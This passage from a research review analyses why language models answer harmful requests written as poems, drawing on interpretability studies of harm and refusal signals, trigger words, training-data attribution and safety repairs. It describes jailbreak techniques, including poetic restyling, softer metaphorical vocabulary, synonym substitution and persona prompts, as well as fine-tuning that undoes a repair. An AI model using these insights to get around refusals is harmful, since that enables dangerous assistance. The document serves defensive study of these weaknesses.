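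The experiment is too small to rank the poetic devices. With 5 changes in 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 35%. The choice of prompts also makes any edit look effective. All the poems started with unsafe answers and all the prose prompts with safe ones, so a label that changed for any reason could only change in the expected direction. Some labels would probably have changed after a rewording that kept every poetic device, but Sorokoletova and colleagues report no control for this. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* found new unsafe answers to 5–13% of harmful requests after ordinary rewording, which is not far below the 16% in this experiment.

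Only explicit harmful vocabulary changed outcomes consistently. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts affected, so this effect is hard to compare with the 16% for poetic devices. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that a successful bypass combines an irregular style with softer, often metaphorical vocabulary.

### Refusals that depend on particular words

If explicit vocabulary matters this much, safety training may have tied refusal partly to particular words. *Refuse without Refusal* shows experimentally that training can do this. The experiment used five versions of a training set of 256 harmful requests, each with a different chosen word, such as "steal". In each version, only the answers to requests containing the chosen word included a refusal statement. The model trained on that version then answered fewer harmless requests containing the same word, while its behaviour on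 requests with the other four words hardly changed.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models learn refusal triggers from harmless parts of harmful training requests, such as phrases that ask for help, as well as from dangerous words. The models refused harmless requests less often as the wording became less similar to the training requests. A poem would usually be even less similar to the training requests than these harmless requests were.

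Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of single words in eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They appended 24 harmful words and 24 neutral words of the same length to 96 prompts, and averaged the differences between the harmful and neutral words in the model's state where the assistant's turn starts. This gave a direction that raised refusal when added and lowered it when subtracted. They used the direction to score 71,583 words in Qwen3.5-4B by how far each shifts the model towards refusal.

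Words that name a style or register, such as "poetic", were among those with the lowest scores. Appending ten such words to harmful prompts lowered refusal by 19 percentage points compared with appending neutral words. The prompts kept all their original words, so a lack of trigger words can't explain the drop. Words the researchers picked by hand because they suggest fiction had no clear effect.

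Zhang and colleagues also replaced the most strongly refusal-inducing word in harmful prompts with a synonym that had no harmful association. Among the 64% of prompts for which they found a suitable synonym, refusal fell by 8 to 23 points, depending on the model. The answers became only slightly more harmful on average, so some of the prompts that were no longer refused may have received fairly mild answers.

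Kwon found that vocabulary mattered less. When Kwon varied harm and alarming words separately, refusal depended mainly on harm, and the main effect of the words was to cause refusals of harmless requests. In another test, Kwon weakened the supplied opening so that a small Qwen model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the rest. The number of alarming words was no better than chance at predicting which requests the model refused. The harm signal did better, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72.

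Reliance on trigger words may partly explain why models answer harmful requests written as verse, but models still refuse most harmful prose requests when the most alarming word is replaced. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether models that complied after a substitution had missed the harm or had recognized it without refusing.

### How the attention features work

Sorokoletova and colleagues then looked inside the model, to test the group's earlier hypothesis that attention differs between verse and prose. The researchers recorded the attention weights for the first 50 tokens of each answer, in 40 layers with 40 heads each. This produced about 600 gigabytes of data, which they reduced to 72 numbers per prompt:

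1. For each prompt token, they kept only the largest weight from any of the 40 heads.
2. They divided the answer into three phases of 16 or 17 tokens.
3. They divided the layers into four groups with similar attention patterns: the first layer, the next four, the next two, and the remaining 33.
4. They sorted the prompt tokens into six types: figurative language, the harmful request, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the", and punctuation, which includes line breaks.
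5. They averaged the weights for each combination of phase, layer group and token type, which gives 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 features.

For phase $p$, layer group $c$ and token type $g$, the feature is

$$f_{p,c,g} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in p,\; \ell \in c,\; i \in g}\; \max_h A^{(t,\ell)}_{h,i}$$

where $A^{(t,\ell)}_{h,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to prompt token $i$ at step $t$ of the answer.

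The researchers trained one probe to tell verse from prose and two others to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, one for prose and one for verse. They kept both versions of each request in the same data split. The last column shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common class.

| Probe | Accuracy | AUROC | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 98.5% | 0.997 | 50% |
| Safe or unsafe, prose | 67.3% | 0.709 | 50%, after balancing |
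| Safe or unsafe, verse | 65.8% | 0.722 | 53% |

More flexible classifiers did about as well. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that Qwen recognises poetic form, so a failure to recognise it can't cause the bypass. They also conclude that verse changes the model's processing in ways largely independent of how the model detects harmful content.

The data do not fully support the second conclusion. Every prompt in the study was harmful, so the safety probes predicted how Qwen would behave rather than whether a prompt was harmful. A model could detect the harm in all 1,200 poems and still answer 563 of them, and a probe for safe answers would not show that it had detected the harm.

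For verse, the safety probe beats a constant guess by only about 13 points. The 72 features have probably lost information that is plain in the text, since a reader can usually tell a refusal from a set of instructions by the 50th token of an answer. The small margin therefore doesn't show that the model contains little information about whether it will refuse.

### Whether length explains the 98.5%

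The poems are on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. Each attention head's weights add up to 1, so the average weight per token is lower in a longer prompt. If a head spread its attention evenly over the prompt, each token would get 1/60, or about 0.017, in a 60-token prose prompt and 1/200, or 0.005, in a 200-token poem. With 25 answer tokens included, the weights would be about 0.012 and 0.004. A probe could use this difference to separate poems from prose without detecting anything poetic.

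Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged scores within each token type instead of adding them up, so a type does not score higher just because it has more tokens. The average still falls as the whole prompt gets longer.

Two of the results look like effects of prompt length. The features with the largest weights in the probe were attention to punctuation and to function words, and higher values of both predicted prose. This would be expected if each token in a short prompt receives more attention. In a plot of the main patterns in the features, the poems formed a tight cluster while the prose prompts spread out. If attention is spread evenly across tokens, doubling a prompt from 40 to 80 tokens lowers the attention per token by 0.0125, but doubling it from 130 to 260 lowers it by only 0.004. Short prompts would therefore vary more even if style had no effect.

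Length may not explain the whole result. The features use the largest attention weight from any head, and a head that concentrates on a few tokens may lose little weight when the prompt gets longer. More attention to figurative language, mainly early in the answer and in layers 5 and 6, also predicted verse, which a simple length effect would not produce. But many prose prompts presumably contain no figurative language, and the paper doesn't specify what value the feature takes for those prompts. If it is zero, the probe could be relying more on the annotators' labels than on Qwen's attention.

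The researchers report no test that controls for length, so length could explain much of the result. They could train a classifier on token count alone, then repeat the main probe on poems and prose prompts of equal length. If the probe still reached about 98%, attention would differ with the form.

### What the averages hide

The group of 33 layers covers most of the model, including the middle layers where other researchers have found components that affect refusal. In the role-play study, three heads in layer 15 of a Llama model had a large effect. If attention to a token changed by 0.1 in only one of the 33 layers, the group average would change by about 0.003. The researchers grouped layers by how similar their attention patterns were on 20 pairs of prompts, so a group may combine layers that play quite different roles in refusal.

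Merging the heads can hide a change completely. Suppose one head gives the harmful words a weight of 0.3 in both prose and verse, while a second head's weight on them drops from 0.2 in prose to 0 in verse. The largest weight is still 0.3, so the features would not change, even if the second head were the one that helps trigger refusal.

The safety probes are harder to interpret because their features are measured during the answer and don't show the model's state before it. Attention during the answer depends partly on what the model has already written, and a model that is giving instructions may attend to the request differently from one that is refusing. Attention to the harmful request was the most important type of feature for predicting safety in both forms. This attention could affect the model's decision, or the decision could affect the attention that follows.

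### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. As Sorokoletova and colleagues summarise it, Jain and Wallace constructed different weights that led to identical predictions, and found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based importance, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention does help explain the output if the alternative weights have to be realistic.

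The debate matters when researchers use attention to draw conclusions about mechanism, but not when they use it only to predict an outcome, because a useful predictor need not be a cause. An attention weight shows how much a head copies from a token but not what information it copies. Suppose a head gives the same word a weight of 0.5 in two prompts, but the information it copies has a harm component of 4 in the first and 0 in the second. The head adds 2 to the harm signal in the first prompt and nothing in the second.

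*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures what attention and MLP layers add to the residual stream, rather than their weights. Early attention outputs made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, while MLPs contributed more to the refusal. In a comparison of 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, harm was already readable in the base models, and tuning strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusal.

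Zhang and colleagues found something similar for single words. In Qwen3.5-4B, the states at the assistant start attended no more to a harmful word than to a neutral one. The late MLPs contributed 73% of the shift towards refusal, and reading the word directly through attention contributed 1%. A map of attention weights would therefore have shown almost no sign of the word's effect on the model's behaviour.

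Sorokoletova and colleagues found a weak safety signal in their features and suggest that much of the relevant computation therefore happens in the MLPs and the residual stream. The later results make this plausible, but the study itself doesn't establish it, because the averaging could also have hidden a signal in attention. They acknowledge that their method discards local peaks and specialised heads, that they tested one model with reasoning off, and that they did not examine the MLPs or the residual stream.

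### Which explanations remain possible

Neither a filter failure nor an unlucky random choice of token is likely to explain Qwen's unsafe answers in this study. The researchers ran the model themselves, describe no external filter, and always took the most probable token.

The remaining failures are still possible. A model can recognise that a text is a poem without recognising that it requests something dangerous, so the 98.5% isn't evidence against missed harm. The vocabulary result is consistent with both missed harm and untriggered refusal. The study doesn't test for lost refusals, but the researchers could use its data to count how many of the 563 unsafe answers to poems began with a refusal. If hardly any did, few refusals were lost after the opening.

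### Related measurements on other changes of style

No published study appears to have measured both the harm signal and the refusal signal in harmful verse, with harmless verse for comparison. *Narrative Paradoxes in LLM Inference* (2026) comes fairly close, but it studies narrative instead of verse. It projects prompts onto a refusal direction in layers 17 to 25 and finds that its narrative jailbreaks score close to harmless requests, while plain harmful requests score much higher. The comparison doesn't include harmless narratives, so the low scores might come from the narrative form. The direction separates AdvBench instructions from TruthfulQA questions, so it may also partly reflect other differences between the two datasets.

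*SpecCloak* (2026) uses behavioural tests and causal interventions to study harmful requests written as engineering specifications. The role-play study included harmless requests, but it kept the wording of every request unchanged, which is impossible when a request is rewritten as verse.

Translation is more like verse because it changes the words but is meant to keep the meaning. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan could identify the language of a text from the residual stream with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1. Accuracy fell to 40% at layer 11, still above the 17% expected by chance, and rose to 96% by layer 18. The harm signal was strongest at layer 9, close to where the language was hardest to identify. Nobody seems to have tested whether Qwen treats verse similarly. If it does, a style probe should do worst in the middle layers, and a harm probe trained on prose should transfer to verse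 there.

Sorokoletova and colleagues propose looking for a direction that represents a "poetic processing mode" and weakening it to see if poems become less effective as jailbreaks. Work on metaphor suggests there may not be a single such direction. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares literal and metaphorical uses of four words in Phi-2, a small, older model. It finds no general marker of figurative language. The metaphorical uses led towards different subjects, such as emotion for "cold" and intelligence for "bright". *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) uses activation patching to study how models identify and interpret metaphors, but its examples are harmless sentences, so the results don't show whether metaphor weakens a harm signal. Metre and line breaks could have a common direction even if metaphors don't.

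### An experiment that could locate the failure in verse

Researchers could narrow down where the refusal fails by measuring the harm and refusal signals in the same poems and then changing each signal separately. Qwen3-14B is a sensible first choice because its answers to the poems are split fairly evenly, with 563 unsafe and 637 safe, but in the role-play study it refused none of the wrapped AdvBench requests.

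Each request would need four forms, and each form would need a harmful and a harmless version, so there would be eight prompts per request:

| Form | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Short plain prose | The normal harm and refusal signals |
| Plain prose as long as the poem | The effect of length |
| Verse with the explicit terms from the prose | The effect of verse when the key words stay the same |
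| Verse with indirect terms | The further effect of changing the vocabulary |

The harmless versions should use the same alarming words in an innocent sense where possible. All eight prompts should ask for the same kind of answer, so that the effect of an extra instruction in the poem isn't mistaken for an effect of style.

The harm signal would come from the last token of the request and the refusal signal from the start of the assistant turn. The choice of layer matters because changing one signal also changes the other if their directions are nearly parallel. *HARC* (2026) finds that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in later layers. *HARC* also measures both directions while the model writes its answer, and researchers could do the same with poetic prompts to look for lost refusals.

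For a quick measure of the outcome, *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) compares the first-token scores of two fixed lists of words:

$$G = \log \sum_{i \in R} e^{z_i} - \log \sum_{j \in C} e^{z_j}$$

$R$ contains words that usually open a refusal, $C$ contains words that usually open a compliant answer, and $z$ is the score the model gives each word. If each list had one word, and the refusing word scored 5 and the compliant word 3, $G$ would be 2 and the refusing word would be about seven times as likely as the compliant one. In one of the audio models, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". Opening words may not separate refusals from compliant answers as cleanly when the prompts are poems, so researchers should still label the full text of each answer.

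The next step is to restore each signal to its normal level. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) does this for AI agents, which may refuse a harmful request in conversation but carry it out when they have access to tools. It replaces the refusal signal in the prompt with tools by its value in the matching prompt without them, then counts how many unsafe actions stop. For a poem, the equivalent is

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{verse}} + \left(v^\top h_{\text{prose}} - v^\top h_{\text{verse}}\right) v$$

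where $v$ is the harmfulness or refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If the signal is 5 in prose and 1 in verse, the patch adds 4 units along $v$ and leaves the rest of the state alone. Researchers would patch the harm signal at the last token of the request and the refusal signal at the assistant start, in separate runs. Both places are easy to find in any prompt, so the poem doesn't need to match the prose word for word.

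A harm patch can fail to restore refusal because the model had already detected the harm, or because it uses information about the harm from other tokens that the patch didn't change. To tell which, researchers should first take the prose request that the model refuses and lower the harm signal at the same token to its level in the harmless version. If the model still refuses, that token alone doesn't control refusal, and they need to patch more of the request before drawing a conclusion about the poem.

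Harmless poems should receive the same kind of patch, using values from their prose versions, and the model should still answer them. The audio study suggests another control, a direction fitted to two groups of harmless examples, which for verse could be harmless poems on two different topics. If patching along this direction restores refusal as often as patching along the harmfulness direction, the repair isn't specific to harm.

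The refusals that remain also need checking. In their study of harmful stories, Bisconti and colleagues noticed that even the resistant models rarely pointed out the harmful content, and suggested that these models may have refused out of general caution. If Qwen refuses harmless poems nearly as often as harmful ones, its refusals of harmful poems are poor evidence that it recognised the harm.

Comparing the two verse forms would show whether explicit vocabulary affects the harm signal or only the refusal signal. If verse with explicit terms still produced a weaker refusal signal than prose of the same length, that would suggest the verse form itself interferes with refusal.

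Saving the residual stream at two positions in all 40 layers would take only about 0.8 megabytes per prompt at 16-bit precision, or roughly 2 gigabytes for a dataset the size of the existing one. Writing and checking the harmless poems would probably take more effort than taking the measurements.

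## What a located failure shows about its origin

If the experiment on Qwen showed that poems leave the harm signal normal but weaken the refusal signal, researchers would know where the model's processing of a poem first departs from its processing of the refused prose request. If restoring the refusal signal then made the model refuse harmful poems and still answer harmless ones, they would also know that the weakened signal causes the model to comply. They still wouldn't know why training left the model that way.

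Several training histories could produce the same readings. The developers may have used few harmful poems in safety training, or some of their examples may have rewarded the model for answering harmful requests. The model may also have refused such poems at one stage of training and stopped after a later one. Probes and patches work on the finished model, so they can't distinguish these histories. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), which compares models that became harmful in different ways, similarly cautions that its own methods, comparing representations and patching the refusal direction, don't by themselves establish whether safety representations have survived or whether anyone could repair them in practice.

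Studies of style often make claims about training. Bisconti and colleagues infer from their attack success rates that safety mechanisms rely on features of ordinary prose and are too weakly connected to harmful intent. *Say It Differently* (2025) suggests that safety training mainly covers explicit harm in neutral phrasing, while models learn to associate politeness or curiosity with helpful answers. Both explanations are plausible, but they can't be tested with attack success rates from finished models. Researchers have to compare models at different stages of training or change the training itself to do that.

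### Comparing a model before and after post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models, which have had only pretraining, with the chat models made from them. The direction that separates true from false statements was very similar in both versions, and the direction from one could be used to steer the other. The refusal direction changed much more. The base model's refusal direction had only a limited effect in the chat model, although the chat model's worked in the base model.

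Post-training seems to build much of the refusal mechanism, but *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that harm is already readable in base models. For verse, researchers could test whether a harm probe separates harmful from harmless poems in both the base model and the chat model. If the probe fails in both, the weakness probably dates from pretraining. If it works only in the base model, post-training has damaged the harm signal. If it works in both but the chat model's refusal signal is weak, post-training either never connected harm in verse to refusal or made the connection and later undid it.

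Released models are poorly suited to such comparisons. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) points out that chat models learn to decline unsafe requests and questions beyond their knowledge from different data and at different stages, so an internal difference between the two kinds of refusal may only reflect how they were trained. The researchers therefore trained their own versions under one protocol. The order of training still mattered, because safety training followed by knowledge training produced high refusal rates on unsafe requests but much worse general ability than the reverse order.

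*Refuse without Refusal* works mainly from base models because developers rarely disclose their safety data. The released Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in the paper's benchmark, and without the model's safety data, outsiders can't determine which part of training is responsible.

### Following refusal through the stages of training

Much of the evidence on individual training stages comes from OLMo, a family of open models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and intermediate versions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) follows a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through five versions. The base model rarely refused harmful requests, and removing its candidate refusal direction changed almost nothing. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them and had a working refusal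 direction. In the later versions, the direction pointed almost the same way, but removing it had a much larger effect. Labunets cautions that the stages differ in data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage.

A controlled experiment in the same paper gives a clearer link between training data and internal structure. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different first tokens. If $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$, the *stable rank* of the first tokens is

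$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

The measure of variety in refusal openings equals 1 if every refusal begins with "I", and 4 if four openings are equally common. More varied openings in training spread the model's refusal states over more directions and made removing a single direction less effective. Repetitive stock phrases may therefore be one reason why a single direction controls so much of refusal. If so, a restyled prompt that weakens this direction could defeat a refusal that depends on little else, but Labunets did not test restyled prompts.

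Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a refusal reversal in OLMo 2 7B to its training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused almost all of their harmful requests, with or without a harmless formatting instruction such as a word limit. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, the model still refused most of the plain requests but gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time when the instruction was present.

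To find the responsible data, Xiao and Aranguri fed the harmful and safe answers to the earlier version of the model and subtracted their average activations. They did the same with the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,341 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity:

$$\text{score}(d) = \cos\left(\bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{safe}},\; \bar a_{\text{preferred}} - \bar a_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

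A high score means that training on pair $d$ should push the model towards the harmful behaviour. Many of the top-ranked pairs were harmful requests whose preferred answer complied and whose rejected answer refused. Other language models had written the answers and GPT-4o had graded them, so the harmful preferences were an accident of automated data collection. Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the DPO stage:

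| Change to the training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Reverse the preference in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Reverse the preference in the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

The results of removing the top-ranked pairs are good evidence that those pairs helped cause the behaviour, because removing random pairs had little effect. The results of reversing the pairs are harder to interpret, because reversing random pairs also reduced harmful answers by about a third.

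To test the internal cause separately, Xiao and Aranguri added the average activation difference to the earlier version. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% when the formatting instruction was present and barely changed otherwise. This experiment alone could not have revealed the mislabelled pairs.

The usual explanation of stylistic bypasses, that safety training lacked examples in the relevant style, would have been wrong or at least incomplete for this model. The case may also bear on the poetry results, because the poems given to Qwen3-14B set conditions on the form of the answer. A similar fault in its training data could make Qwen answer more of these poems even if verse had no effect.

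In OLMo 3 7B, Xiao and Aranguri found a group of role-play prompts that drew harmful answers 39.3% of the time before DPO and 70.0% afterwards. They selected these prompts from a set on which the model's behaviour changed during DPO, so the figures don't estimate the effect of DPO on role-play in general. They didn't retrain OLMo 3 to confirm which data caused the increase.

The OLMo measurements cover refusal but not whether the model detects harm. Zhao and colleagues proposed also tracking the harmfulness direction through training, which could show whether a model learns to detect harm in a new style before it learns to refuse harmful requests in that style.

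### Adding restyled examples to safety training

If the lack of harmful poems in training caused the failure, adding some should help. In a related experiment, *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 instructions written as lists or poems and added 50 safety examples in one of several styles. Only safety examples in the same style as the instructions fully preserved the model's safety in both settings.

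This suggests that safety training transfers imperfectly between styles. But the experiment tested how to protect a finished chat model from further fine-tuning, not why the original model was vulnerable. A more direct test would start from a version that has had no safety training and produce three copies:

| Extra examples for each copy | What the copy tests |
|---|---|
| None | The original weakness |
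| Harmful and harmless prose | The effect of more safety training in general |
| The same requests as poems | The effect of covering verse |

The harmless poems prevent the model from succeeding by refusing all verse. Researchers would test each copy on new poems and on styles absent from training, such as fables or letters. If the third copy refuses harmful poems but still answers harmful fables, it has probably learned a link specific to verse. If it refuses both and still answers the harmless versions, it has learned something more general about harmful intent.

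Even a clear success would not prove that a lack of poems caused the original failure, because adding enough correct refusals might also have overcome the mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2. Researchers would need to search the original data for harmful poems and check which answers the training rewarded.

Measuring the harm and refusal signals in all three copies would show which stage accounts for the training result. If the third copy has a stronger harm signal in verse than the second, the extra poems have improved its recognition of harm. If only its refusal signal is stronger, they have improved the link from harm to refusal. Sorokoletova and colleagues recommend training that connects recognition of format with recognition of intent, so that a change of style doesn't separate understanding from refusal. The connection between format and intent is different from the connection between understanding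 and refusal, and a developer would want to know which one is missing before choosing the training data.

### Whether the location predicts the best repair

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a fact is best edited in the layers where it is located, much as one might repair a model where it fails. They used GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew, such as the location of the Space Needle. To locate a fact, they added noise to the words naming its subject, restored the original states in a few layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

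The effect of restoring a layer was a poor predictor of how well edits to that layer worked, although edits should work best where restoration has the largest effect if facts are easiest to change where a model stores them. The correlation between restoration effect and edit success was −0.13 in layer 6, the standard place to edit, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the location results raised this only to 94.8%.

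Part of the explanation may be that the edits worked almost everywhere. Their average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for the location results to predict. However, Hase and colleagues report that the finding held for other editing methods, measures and models. When they designed an editing task to resemble the localisation test as closely as possible, the two results correlated, but the choice of layer still predicted editing success much better.

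*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that localisation methods differ in what they find. Some find components that convert a fact into the required form of answer, and edits there often fail when the question changes form. Edits where the model retrieves the fact were more robust. For restyled requests, a repair that only strengthens the usual refusing words might work for prose but fail for verse, while a repair closer to where the model recognises harm might work for both.

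*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) studied attention heads that earlier research had linked to truthfulness. With a simple editing method, editing those heads worked much better than editing random ones. But when the researchers searched for the best possible edit, 16 randomly chosen heads worked just as well, so a successful edit at the expected heads was not evidence that truthfulness was located there. A repair of refusal likewise needs to be compared with equally well-optimised edits at random sites.

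*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of making models forget information, accurately identified a component that the researchers had inserted, but the component's location did not predict the better place to intervene. The paper concludes only that localisation isn't enough to choose which parameters to change, not that it is uninformative. None of these studies concerned refusal, which may be easier or harder to repair than a fact.

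### Strengthening the link from harm to refusal

*HARC* offers a more relevant test because it bases a repair on a diagnosis. The researchers first compared three kinds of successful jailbreak in late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Persona prompts left the harm signal strong but weakened the refusal signal. Requests disguised as programming tasks weakened both. Prompts rewritten by another model weakened the harm signal but left the refusal signal strong, which is puzzling because the model still complied.

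Both signals became strong again while the models answered the persona prompts and the rewritten ones, but by then they had begun to comply. The repair therefore trains the model to have strong harm and refusal signals on harmful requests, both before and during the answer. For the prompt, the training penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the model's states and the two directions, and $m$ is the level that training aims for. If $m$ were 0.5 and the signals were 0.6 and 0.1, the penalty would be 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the training penalises either signal if it is above zero. Although the method's name describes this as coupling, the penalty has no term that makes one signal depend on the other. It rewards the model for having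 both.

The diagnosis correctly predicted that the training would be weak against programming prompts, which produced little of either signal for it to strengthen. Their success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. The success rate for persuasion fell much further, from 65.5% to 1.0% in Llama and from 72.8% to 4.0% in Qwen, and the rate for nested fiction fell to 1.0% in both. The researchers did not test verse. If poems erase the harm signal as thoroughly as the programming prompts did, the training would probably help little against them.

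However, knowing which stage failed did not fully determine the repair. Versions trained only on the prompt or only on the answer reduced harmful answers about as much on average as the full method, though they differed in which jailbreaks they stopped. DPO, which uses no internal diagnosis, reduced the success rate of the programming prompts in Llama to 15.7%, lower than HARC did. But it also made the model refuse 48.8% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 3.5% after HARC.

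HARC also refused far fewer harmless questions than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which is the best argument for a targeted repair. But HARC, unlike the ordinary fine-tuning, includes another penalty that keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's, so the main comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from targeting the two signals.

### Training several ways to refuse

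Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, address a different weakness. In the models they tested, removing one refusal direction was enough to produce many harmful answers, and six kinds of jailbreak all weakened that direction. They therefore trained models to refuse without relying on that direction. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controls refusal, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to keep refusing.

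The test on Llama 3 8B suggests that this worked as intended. Removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. The rate rose to 97% in a comparison version where training had removed only the latest direction in each round. The jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, but none suppressed all five. The other five were barely active on any prompt, so the ten directions aren't equally useful for refusal.

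The table compares the two methods' average attack success rates and their refusals of harmless XSTest questions. The averages cover different jailbreaks and use different judges, so the changes within each row are more informative than comparisons between the methods.

| Method and model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
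| HARC, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 9.2% | 10.9% | 3.5% |
| HARC, Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2% | 13.3% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Fail-Closed, Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 28% | 54% |
| Fail-Closed, Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Fail-Closed, Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 2% | 12% |
| Fail-Closed, Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 0% | 24% |
| Fail-Closed, Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 6% | 4% |

Fail-Closed Alignment made four of the five models refuse more harmless questions. This result comes from only 50 questions per model, and the training included other questions from the same collection, so the increase could be larger on unfamiliar questions. The models still answered at least 96% of ordinary harmless instructions.

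Coalson and Hong's main tests included persuasion and human-written role-play, but not verse. Persuasion succeeded at most 7.5% of the time before the repair, which left little room for improvement. Role-play and similar templates gave a stronger test, and their success rate against Gemma 2 9B fell from 47.1% to 1.2%. Prompts with reversed word order still succeeded against that model 21.5% of the time, down from 82.0%.

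Having several routes to refusal helps only if the harmful request activates at least one. If a poem keeps the model from detecting the harm, every route may stay inactive, and Latent Guard would probably miss the harm too. Training on restyled examples or using a separate filter would make more sense in that case.

A diagnosis therefore seems more useful for ruling out repairs than for choosing the best one. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal states and trains it to resist harmful answers, without first locating a refusal direction. In Coalson and Hong's tests, average attack success was 2.1% with this training and 1.6% with their own method. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, though their method refused fewer harmless questions. If refusal depends on many interacting components, training that changes the whole model can succeed without anyone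 knowing which component failed.

The same flexibility can make a narrow repair easy to undo. *HARC* reports that someone with access to the weights could break its repair by training the model on about 160 harmful examples. It attributes this partly to the repair's small footprint, which also helps preserve the model's other abilities.

### How far the findings generalise

A diagnosis applies to a particular model and kind of prompt, since the weakened signal differed between models in Zhao and colleagues' tests and between jailbreaks in HARC's. A result for poems in Qwen3-14B would therefore suggest only a hypothesis about poems in Llama, and a weaker one about stories.

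Most of the internal evidence comes from open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, though *HARC* also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The most suitable layers were at similar relative depths in the small and large Llama models, which suggests that some of the internal organisation carries over. The vulnerability can grow with size. Programming prompts succeeded 68.8% of the time against the unrepaired 70-billion-parameter Llama, about twice the rate for the smaller one, and HARC reduced this to 24.2%. In Xiao and Aranguri's study, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests with formatting instructions, compared with 7.63% for the smaller model.

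Evidence about training is even more limited. Xiao and Aranguri describe OLMo as the only recent, competitive open model family with the data and intermediate versions that their retraining test requires. With only a model's final weights, outsiders can look for the stage where refusal fails, but they cannot trace that failure to particular training examples.

Outsiders can do neither with closed models, so they can only make an informed guess from open ones. The developers of closed models have the weights, earlier versions and training data, so they could run every test described here.
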